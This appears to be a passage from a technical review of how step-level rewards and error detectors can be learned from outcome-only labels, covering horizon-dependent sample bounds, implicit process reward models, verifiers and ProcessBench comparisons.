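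Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π, and let Ĵ(π) be the average that the learned rewards predict for it. With m episodes for fitting and returns between 0 and 1, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ)/m).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward models and C is the state-action coverage coefficient. C is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of the probability that π reaches the pair divided by the pair's probability in the data.

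Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step, the state is just the step number, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the first action does so with probability 1, compared with 1/2 in the data, so C = 2 however long the episode is. Trajectory coverage instead compares the probabilities of whole episodes. This policy always produces the same episode, which has probability 1/2ᴴ in the data, so the ratio is 1,024 for ten steps and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Many researchers had expected the data needed to learn from outcomes to grow exponentially in this way.

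The theorem assumes that the return is the exact sum of step rewards, that each reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the true reward model is among the candidates. Because the algorithm in step 3 might return any policy in its class, the guarantee for the final policy uses the largest C in that class. A more cautious version of the algorithm chooses the policy whose lowest predicted value across all models that fit the data is highest. This version needs the data to cover only the best policy.

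Coverage rules out the earlier example in which every episode contained one step of type A and one of type B. No episode in that data takes B twice, so C is infinite for a policy that does.

### Why cancelling errors do little harm

Least squares fits only episode totals, so it can miss errors that cancel within an episode. The central lemma of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie shows that such errors also nearly cancel under other policies.

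Suppose many episodes in the data pass through the same state, and the errors before it add up to 0.3 in half of these episodes and −0.3 in the other half. What happens after the state does not depend on how the agent reached it (the Markov property), so the later errors cannot cancel both totals. The error in the return is then at least 0.3 in at least half of these episodes, which would show up in the squared error. For a good fit, the errors before a common state s must therefore add up to nearly the same number, Φ(s), in every episode that reaches it, and the errors after it must add up to about −Φ(s).

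The error on a step from s to s′ is then close to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential difference described earlier. These differences cancel over any whole episode, so the estimated total is nearly right for a new policy that passes through the same states. The errors may not take this form at rare states, but the new policy visits those at most C times as often as the data do.

The proof bounds the squared error, which grows by a factor of order H³C when the policy changes. One factor of H comes from the chance of meeting a rare state at any of the H steps. The other two arise because small leftover errors add up over the episode, and the sum is then squared.

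The guarantee therefore covers the values of policies but not single step rewards, which can be wrong by any potential difference.

### What a longer episode costs

If C, |R| and the range of the returns stay the same, m has to grow in proportion to H³ to keep the bound constant, so doubling the horizon multiplies the sufficient number of episodes by eight. If the learner instead considers two possible rewards at each step, there are 2ᴴ candidate models, so doubling the horizon also doubles log|R| and the increase is roughly sixteenfold.

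If each step's reward can be as large as 1 and the target absolute error stays the same, the number of episodes needed grows with H⁵. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compare this with an H² bound for a similar algorithm that sees every step reward. The gap is a factor of H³, or 1,000 for ten steps. They acknowledge the gap and leave open whether it can be reduced. Their claim that outcome labels are no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon" therefore allows for a large difference in practice.

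The bound is useful for growth rates but not for planning a data set. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 250 billion episodes, even for ten steps, C = 2 and 1,000 candidate models.

A construction in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) illustrates why learning from noisy outcome labels takes more data. Each episode has H steps, and at each step one action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. Actions in the data are chosen at random, and each episode is labeled either 0 or H, with an average equal to its return. Switching one action changes the chance of the label H by only Δ/H, so a learner that compares average labels needs a number of episodes proportional to H²/Δ² to find the better action at a given step. If each step instead had its own 0-or-1 label, with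 an average equal to that step's reward, the number would be proportional to 1/Δ², so with ten steps the outcome label requires 100 times as many episodes.

These results concern fixed data. For agents that collect their own data by exploring, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses only episode-level rewards, but also identifies a fundamental gap between the amounts of data needed with outcome feedback and with step feedback.

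### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Engineers can also turn outcomes into step scores by sampling continuations. The Q-value of an action under a policy μ is the average return from that step onwards if the agent takes the action and then follows μ. The advantage is the Q-value minus the average return that μ gets from the same state. In the earlier example of Monte Carlo labelling, the soft label fell from 0.75 before a step to 0.25 after it, so the step's estimated Q-value is 0.25 and its estimated advantage is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

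Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that an agent can use the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards without changing which policy is best. For a policy π, these advantages add up on average to J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) does not depend on π. Q-values lack this property because each one counts all the later rewards again.

The counterexample has two steps, and in the first the agent moves to b or c with no reward. At b it can then earn 1 or 0, and at c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ moves to b and always takes the worse second action, so moving to b has a Q-value of 0 and moving to c has a Q-value of 1/2. The table shows the totals when the agent takes the better second action.

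| First move | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values moves to c and loses a third of the possible return.

This is a good reason not to add up soft labels as rewards, but it doesn't count against using them to choose between next steps from the same prefix, because Q-values and advantages rank those steps the same way. The positive result is also only about which policy is best, and the agent may still take a long time to find that policy. If μ almost never solves a problem, nearly all the advantages estimated from a few continuations will be zero.

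### A signal that fades with distance

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a process with a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end and asks how many verdicts it takes to tell whether step t was faulty. The two hypotheses, faulty and sound, give different probabilities for the state just after step t, and Δ² measures that difference. Everything after step t works in the same way under both. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, where η is below 1. Any test that uses only the verdicts then needs at least

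(1 − ε)²/(η^(H−t) Δ²)

episodes, where ε is the sum of the test's two error probabilities.

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, each step has a 5% chance of switching it, and it passes if it ends on track. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Being on track ten steps before the end raises the chance of passing by 35 percentage points. Being on track fifty steps before the end raises it by only 0.5 points, and the bound is about 38,000 times as high as for the last step. Checking the state halfway would reduce that factor to about 190.

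Solving the formula for distance gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which a given number of verdicts could be enough. With a million verdicts and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps when η = 0.9.

The main weakness is that the bound covers only tests that ignore the intermediate states, although the learner in Emadi's model can see them. If the learner in the example can tell the two states apart, it can use 1,000 episodes to estimate the switching rate at each of the 50 steps, then combine these rates to calculate the effect on the verdict with a standard error of about 11%. Comparing verdicts alone would take about three million episodes to reach the same precision. But in a written solution, the learner first has to recognise when differently worded prefixes are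 in the same state. If it can't, the bound is more relevant.

Emadi argues that the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie does not apply to deep processes because coverage worsens exponentially with length. Coverage can worsen this way. In the earlier example of 50-step solutions with a 10% error rate per step, only about 0.5% were right, so a policy that never errs has a C of about 194. However, poor coverage alone does not create a gap between the two kinds of label. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of C/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, whichever labels it uses.

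The paper also argues that extra continuations from one prefix soon stop helping. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations give only about as much information as five independent ones. This limit matters for averages over many prefixes. It doesn't affect Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates the value of one prefix, because continuations that a model samples independently have uncorrelated outcomes once the prefix is fixed.

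The decay bound is based on a standard inequality from information theory, and there is little reason to doubt it under its assumptions. Whether it applies to language models is much less certain. The paper is a preprint by a single author with unresolved citations, and its main tests of the decay use artificial chains with a known η, so it provides little evidence about how quickly the signal fades in real solutions.

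### A claimed gap of order H/ln H

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) compares the number of labelled solutions needed to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution reaches the right answer. Guo claims that for solutions with H steps, outcome labels require about H/ln H times as many solutions as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This claim depends on the condition that two models can give the same final answers equally often while differing in their intermediate steps.

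The proof sketch uses H models that each have one weak step in a different place. For example, a ten-step model that errs 10% of the time at one step and 5% at each of the others is right about 57% of the time, wherever the weak step is. Step labels would show which step is weak, but the verdicts have the same distribution in every case, so even an unlimited number of them could not locate it on their own. A learner that also reads the solutions might find the weak step, depending on what the text reveals. The example therefore shows a possible failure of identifiability, but it does not explain why the data requirement should be H/ln H.

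The claimed ratio also doesn't follow from the bounds in the theorem. The error with m solutions is at most dH ln(m/H)/m for step labels and at least dH ln(m)/m for outcome labels, where d measures the complexity of the class of verifiers. These bounds differ only in the logarithm. For H = 20, d = 10 and an error of 0.1, they give about 12,900 and 19,800 solutions, a ratio of 1.5 instead of the claimed 6.7. Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on mathematics problems, but a single ratio cannot confirm how the extra data needed grows with length. The thesis is therefore weak evidence for a gap of the claimed size.

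Guo points out that a gap of H/ln H would not contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's claim, because that claim holds only up to polynomial factors in H.

### Different labels and different goals

| | Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | Emadi | Guo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | Exact return | One verdict | One verdict |
| Goal | Values of policies | Whether a given step was faulty | Whether a solution is right |
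| Cost of outcome labels | At most of order H³ episodes, for fixed C and \|R\| | Exponential in the number of later steps, using verdicts alone | Claimed to be H/ln H times the cost of step labels |

A verdict becomes a return if every step gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets 1 if the solution is right. The last state must then contain enough information to determine whether the solution is right, and the obvious choice of state is the whole prefix. But only one sequence of steps leads to each prefix, so state-action coverage becomes as demanding as trajectory coverage. In the example with two random choices per step, C rises from 2 to 2ᴴ. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge this for language models that treat each token as an action. Their guarantee is more useful for a robot or a game, where different histories often lead to the same state.

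Putting the whole reward on the last step also gives the right value for every policy. Like the potential differences above, however, it does not help locate the faulty step.

### Comparison with random bags

In learning from label proportions (LLP), the number of bags need not grow with the bag size when the bags are random. The first part of the proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie gives a similar result. For new episodes from the policy that produced the data, the mean squared error of the predicted return is at most of order log(|R|/δ)/m, which does not depend on the episode length H. The factor H³ appears only when the policy changes.

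If the steps were independent, their errors could not cancel systematically, and the mean squared error of the return would be at least H times that of a single step. If a new policy also drew its steps independently, with each kind of step at most C times as common as before, the mean squared error of its return would be at most HC times that of the old policy's return, instead of H³C times.

The last factor of H comes from the change of distribution. Suppose the learned rewards are 0.1 too high for a robot's strides and 0.1 too low for its stumbles. If the data has equal numbers of strides and stumbles, the errors cancel on average, but a policy that only strides has a total error of 0.1H. LLP theory assumes independent instances and an unchanged distribution, so none of these factors appears.

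The two theories also use different measures of error. LLP bounds the average loss per instance, while the horizon bound concerns the whole return. An error of 0.01 per step may be acceptable when predicting single instances, but if it always has the same sign, it adds up to 1 over 100 steps, which is the entire range of the return.

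## Verifiers trained on final answers as judges of single steps

An engineer who has only outcome labels can train a verifier to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, then read its prediction after every step. Verifiers began as a way to choose between complete solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one a verifier ranked highest. They tested this method on GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and found that it improved more with extra training data than fine-tuning the language model did.

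Choosing a solution requires a judgment about the whole bag of steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguished errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning. They concluded that outcome labels can reduce wrong answers with relatively little labelling, but that reducing reasoning errors requires step labels or an approximation of them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI later collected step labels in PRM800K, a data set of about 40,000 solutions in which people marked the first error.

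### What a score halfway through a solution means

Suppose a verifier trains on every prefix of each solution, labelled with the verdict on the whole solution. This is the instance-level loss, so the best prediction for a prefix is the average verdict on the solutions that begin with it. The verifier's score for a prefix therefore estimates the chance that the model that wrote the training solutions will reach the right answer from that point. In reinforcement learning, this chance is called the value of the prefix.

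Value and correctness can disagree, as with the soft labels of Monte Carlo labelling. Suppose the chance of success is 0.8 at the start of an easy problem and 0.2 at the start of a hard one. In the easy problem, a slip that the model often notices later lowers the chance to 0.5. In the hard problem, three correct steps raise it to 0.3. Any cut-off low enough to pass the three correct steps also passes the slip. Changes in value work better here, since the slip causes a fall of 0.3 and the correct steps cause a rise of 0.1. But the value also falls when a correct step begins a method that the model rarely completes.

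A verifier that trains only on complete solutions may not even estimate value. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested ordinary reward models, which learn from pairs of responses labelled to show the better one and train only on the score at the end. An eight-billion-parameter model picked the better response 90.3% of the time from the full text, but 52.0% of the time from the first half of each response, which is close to guessing.

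### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, the usual test of step scores, has about 3,400 solutions to problems from four sources. GSM8K is the easiest, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are harder. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution that has one.

A scorer must identify exactly that step in a wrong solution and flag nothing in a correct one. If its accuracy is a on wrong solutions and b on correct ones, its F1 score is 2ab/(a + b). With a = 51.2% and b = 91.7%, for example, F1 is 65.7. A scorer that never flags anything gets every correct solution right but has an F1 of 0. The overall result is the average F1 over the four sources.

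Many scorers need a cut-off or another setting, which researchers often choose using step labels from one of the four sources. Results for "outcome-trained" scorers therefore often depend on these labels, although the scorers are not trained on them.

### Rewards from the ratio of two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, get step scores from a model that trains only on complete solutions. They start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference and train the other. The reward for a solution y is

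r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained copy would write y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Training can use the log loss, with a sigmoid to convert r(y) into a predicted probability that the answer is right.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token has a share of the reward, and the shares within a step add up to the step's reward. Suppose β = 1 and the trained copy is twice as likely as the reference to write step one, an eighth as likely to write step two and twice as likely to write step three. The step rewards are 0.69, −2.08 and 0.69, and the total is −0.69. Only step two has a negative reward, although no step had a label. Yuan and colleagues call a model used this way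 an implicit PRM.

They also prove what the running total means. For any prefix, it equals

β log(average of exp(r(y)/β)),

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. For example, suppose the reference writes a prefix with probability 0.1 and then one of two endings with equal probability. The trained copy writes the prefix with probability 0.2, followed by the first ending three quarters of the time and the second ending one quarter of the time. The probability ratios for the two complete solutions are 0.15/0.05 = 3 and 0.05/0.05 = 1. Their average is 2, which is also the ratio for the prefix.

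The exponential gives more weight to the best endings. If two equally likely endings have rewards of 0.2 and −0.2, their plain average is 0, but the formula gives 0.165 at β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. For fixed rewards, the formula approaches the plain average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks, so it lies between the soft and hard labels of Monte Carlo labelling. Yuan and colleagues argue that it could avoid the underestimates of soft labels and the overestimates of hard ones, but a number between two poor estimates can still be far from the true value.

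They trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. By their estimate, collecting step labels from continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, takes 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes. When they used the scores to choose among up to 64 solutions to a problem, the implicit PRMs beat their own version of *Math-Shepherd* and six existing reward models. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training did not improve the results further. The scores therefore help to choose a solution, but this is weak evidence that they locate errors.

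### What the total leaves open

The formula for the running total holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned any mathematics. It shows that the score for a prefix is consistent with the model's own rewards for complete solutions, but those rewards may be wrong.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that training constrains only the total for a complete solution, but users read the parts. In the three-step example, a trained copy that was half as likely as the reference to write step one and equally likely to write the others would also give a total of −0.69, but would assign all of it to step one. Gao and colleagues warn that the parts may reflect formatting or other features that happen to go with success.

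If the training data included the reward of every possible solution, this ambiguity would disappear. The trained copy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the rewards would determine every probability and therefore each token's share. Ordinary return decomposition lacks this constraint, which is why potentials can shift its step rewards freely. But training data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible solutions, and even if they contained all of them, the shares would measure changes in expected reward rather than correctness.

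Another weakness of implicit reward models is that their reward is tied to exact words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared them with explicit reward models, which calculate a score from the network's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones picked the right response only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

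Their analysis of training explains how this can happen. Making one wording more likely makes other words that could appear in its place less likely, including words with the same meaning. An explicit model can treat a paraphrase like the original if the network represents the two similarly.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. They used routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit models learned to judge these routes without learning to write them. They distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but could not write a single valid route.

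All these experiments scored complete responses, so they are indirect evidence about scoring single steps. The implicit models also did at least as well as the explicit ones when the subject changed instead of the wording. But a step scorer has to handle many wordings of the same correct step, and the implicit models were weakest when the wording changed.

### Training on every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but change how it trains:

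1. Add up the token shares in a prefix and divide by the number of tokens, so that long prefixes do not get extreme scores.
2. Compare this average with the verdict on the whole solution, and do so at every token.
3. Push the average above a margin in right solutions and below the negative of that margin in wrong ones.
4. To score a step, take the change in the undivided total over that step.

The training set contains one right and one wrong solution to each problem, so the scores are not calibrated probabilities of success, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The pairing is useful for judging steps because a problem's difficulty no longer predicts whether a solution is right. It also excludes any problem that the model always solved or always failed in its five attempts.

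The table compares this method with an implicit PRM. "Choosing" is the average percentage of problems solved when the scorer picks one solution from 4, 16 or 64.

| Base model | Choosing, implicit PRM | Choosing, every prefix | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
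| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

For three of the four base models, the two methods were almost equally good at choosing solutions, but training on every prefix was clearly better at locating errors. The log-ratio itself may matter little. Q-RM, an explicit reward model in the same tests, had an F1 score of 38.2 with the smallest Qwen model and 45.3 with the largest.

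Choosing solutions and judging single steps benefited from different prefix weights in training. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving late prefixes more weight than early ones raised accuracy at choosing solutions on one test from 43.1% to 46.5% but lowered the ProcessBench score from 40.1 to 37.2.

The improved step scores also helped when Gao and colleagues used them to train a policy. With Qwen3-0.6B, training on final answers alone gave an average accuracy of 14.5% on five benchmarks. Adding rewards from an implicit PRM lowered it to 13.3%, while adding those from the model trained on every prefix raised it to 16.3%.

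Nikulkov's method trains an explicit reward model with two penalties added to the usual loss, one for the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and one for the gap between the scores of neighbouring tokens. During training, each penalty changes only the earlier of the two scores. The best intermediate score is then the expected final score, given the text so far. Accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 52.0% to 74.3% for the eight-billion-parameter model above, and from 60.1% to 88.9% with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model's accuracy on full responses stayed almost the same.

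The intermediate scores only approximate the expected final score. High scores tended to rise further by the end of the response, which suggests that the model had not used all the information in the text. Nikulkov also notes that the expected outcome of a prefix differs from its quality. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the mistake, then partly recovered because the later numbers were correct. If prefixes were instead labelled wrong whenever they contained an error, every prefix after the mistake would also be labelled wrong.

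### The any-error rule for prefixes

Jia and colleagues try to learn correctness directly, under the rule that a solution is wrong if any of its prefixes contains an error. A language model reads the solution from left to right, and after each step a small classifier turns the model's internal state into an error probability. This probability therefore cannot depend on later steps.

Using the highest error probability as the prediction for the whole solution failed because a scorer can predict every verdict from the last prefix alone. In the trial run, the ProcessBench score rose at first and then collapsed. The average error probability over 1,024 wrong solutions stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped.

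The softmax-weighted average that replaced the maximum weights each prefix by exp(pₜ/α) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all prefixes in the solution, where pₜ is the prefix's error probability and α is the temperature. Suppose a solution has two correct prefixes, each with an error probability of 0.1, and two wrong ones, each with 0.9.

| Rule | Weight of each correct prefix | Weight of each wrong prefix | Prediction for the solution |
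|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Softmax, α = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Every prefix has some weight, so all of them receive a training signal. A high temperature brings the prediction close to the plain average.

The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which is too high for the uniqueness theorem described earlier to apply. Error probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at this temperature no prefix can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another, and the rule is closer to averaging than to taking the maximum. Suppose only the last of ten prefixes is wrong. If the scorer gives every prefix its true label, the predicted error probability for the whole solution is 0.23. The log loss is then 1.46, about twice the loss from predicting 0.5. The scorer can reduce the loss on that solution by raising the error probabilities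 of the nine correct prefixes. The main results therefore support the weakest-link principle less strongly than they might appear to.

Training also treats the weights as constants when it calculates how to change the scores. Otherwise, raising a low score would also raise its weight and pull the average towards it. In the last row of the table, for example, raising one of the scores of 0.1 would slightly reduce the prediction for the solution. On a wrong solution, training would then push that score even lower, making an early error that the scorer had missed harder to detect. In a test on PRM800K at α = 0.2, holding the weights constant raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3. Holding them constant does not change the best possible scores, but the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches them.

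The method works as intended in one of their examples, a solution that counts the ways to seat 14 delegates by country. The first two steps are right, but the third gives 6 × 518,400 as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The error probabilities after the four steps are 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99.

### Results on ProcessBench

For the main comparison, Jia and colleagues took the solutions in the *Math-Shepherd* training set, discarded the step labels and kept the labels marking each final answer as correct or incorrect. The table gives the average F1 for scorers built on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Math-Shepherd*, SCAN, OmegaPRM and PQM rely on sampled continuations, and PQM learns to rank steps by their estimated Q-values.

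| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted average | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 21.8 | 27.8 |

They chose the temperature by the 7B model's F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The cut-offs for PQM, OmegaPRM and the implicit PRM also came from that part, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but all these figures depend on step labels. Without MATH, the lead over PQM at 7B shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. The evidence is stronger at 3B, where the average on the other three sources is 36.0, compared with 29.8 for the implicit PRM.

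The 7B lead comes from the easier problems, since PQM did better on the two harder sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the softmax-weighted scorer passed 84.6% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 11.3% of the wrong ones. Raising the temperature improved results on the two harder sources and worsened them on GSM8K.

When Jia and colleagues used the 7B scorers to choose between solutions, the softmax-weighted scorer averaged 55.2%, *Math-Shepherd* 53.8% and the implicit PRM 49.6%. Taking the most common answer gave 50.2%, slightly better than the implicit PRM. Yuan and colleagues had found the implicit PRM better than *Math-Shepherd*, so which of the two does better depends on the training data and set-up.

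### When right answers come from wrong reasoning

Solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake break the any-error rule, so Jia and colleagues also built a training set from PRM800K without using final answers. They labelled a solution as wrong if people had marked an error anywhere in it, and discarded the error's position. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 30,000 solutions labelled this way, with α = 0.2, had an average F1 of 64.3, close to that of a scorer also trained on the error positions.

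In a similar test on questions from 14 fields, including law, physics and psychology, the scorer trained on labels for whole solutions had an F1 of 46.0, and the scorer trained on labels for every step had an F1 of 49.5. Both wrongly flagged an error in about two thirds of the correct solutions.

These are the best results for learning about steps from labels on whole solutions, but the labels took a lot of work to produce. Certifying that a solution contains no error requires reading all of it, so leaving out the position of an error saves little work.

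The gap between 64.3 and the 40.2 that the 7B model reached with final answers may not be due only to incorrect reasoning with right answers, because the two experiments also used different base models, solutions and temperatures. When Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in the PRM800K set with faulty ones still labelled "correct", the F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This test may understate the problem, because in practice the mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer are often of particular kinds, such as the repaired slips described earlier, which a scorer can learn to ignore.

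### Outcome-trained and step-trained scorers

The table compares the average ProcessBench scores of models trained on different labels. Nikulkov reports the figures for the Llama-based scorers and the top three step-trained ones.

| Scorer | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Steps, marked by people | 56.5 |
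| Log-ratio trained on every prefix, Qwen3-8B | Final answers | 45.6 |
| Nikulkov's two penalties, Llama-3.1-8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Implicit PRM, Llama-3.1-8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| Softmax-weighted average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final answers | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels | Steps, from continuations | 28.9 |

The ranking of the four scorers trained on final answers is uncertain. Implicit PRMs of similar size scored 32.5 in the tests by Jia and colleagues, 42.2 in those by Gao and colleagues and 43.2 in Nikulkov's. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the four. Training data also matter a lot, since Nikulkov's method scored only 23.7 when the model learned from general preferences instead of mathematics.

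The best step-trained scorers lead by too much for such differences to explain easily. Jia and colleagues say that their method still lags behind models trained on human step labels. But labels on every step do not ensure a high score. Of the two scorers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step labels, the one trained on human labels scored almost twice as high as the one trained on sampled continuations, which also scored below all four scorers that used only final answers.
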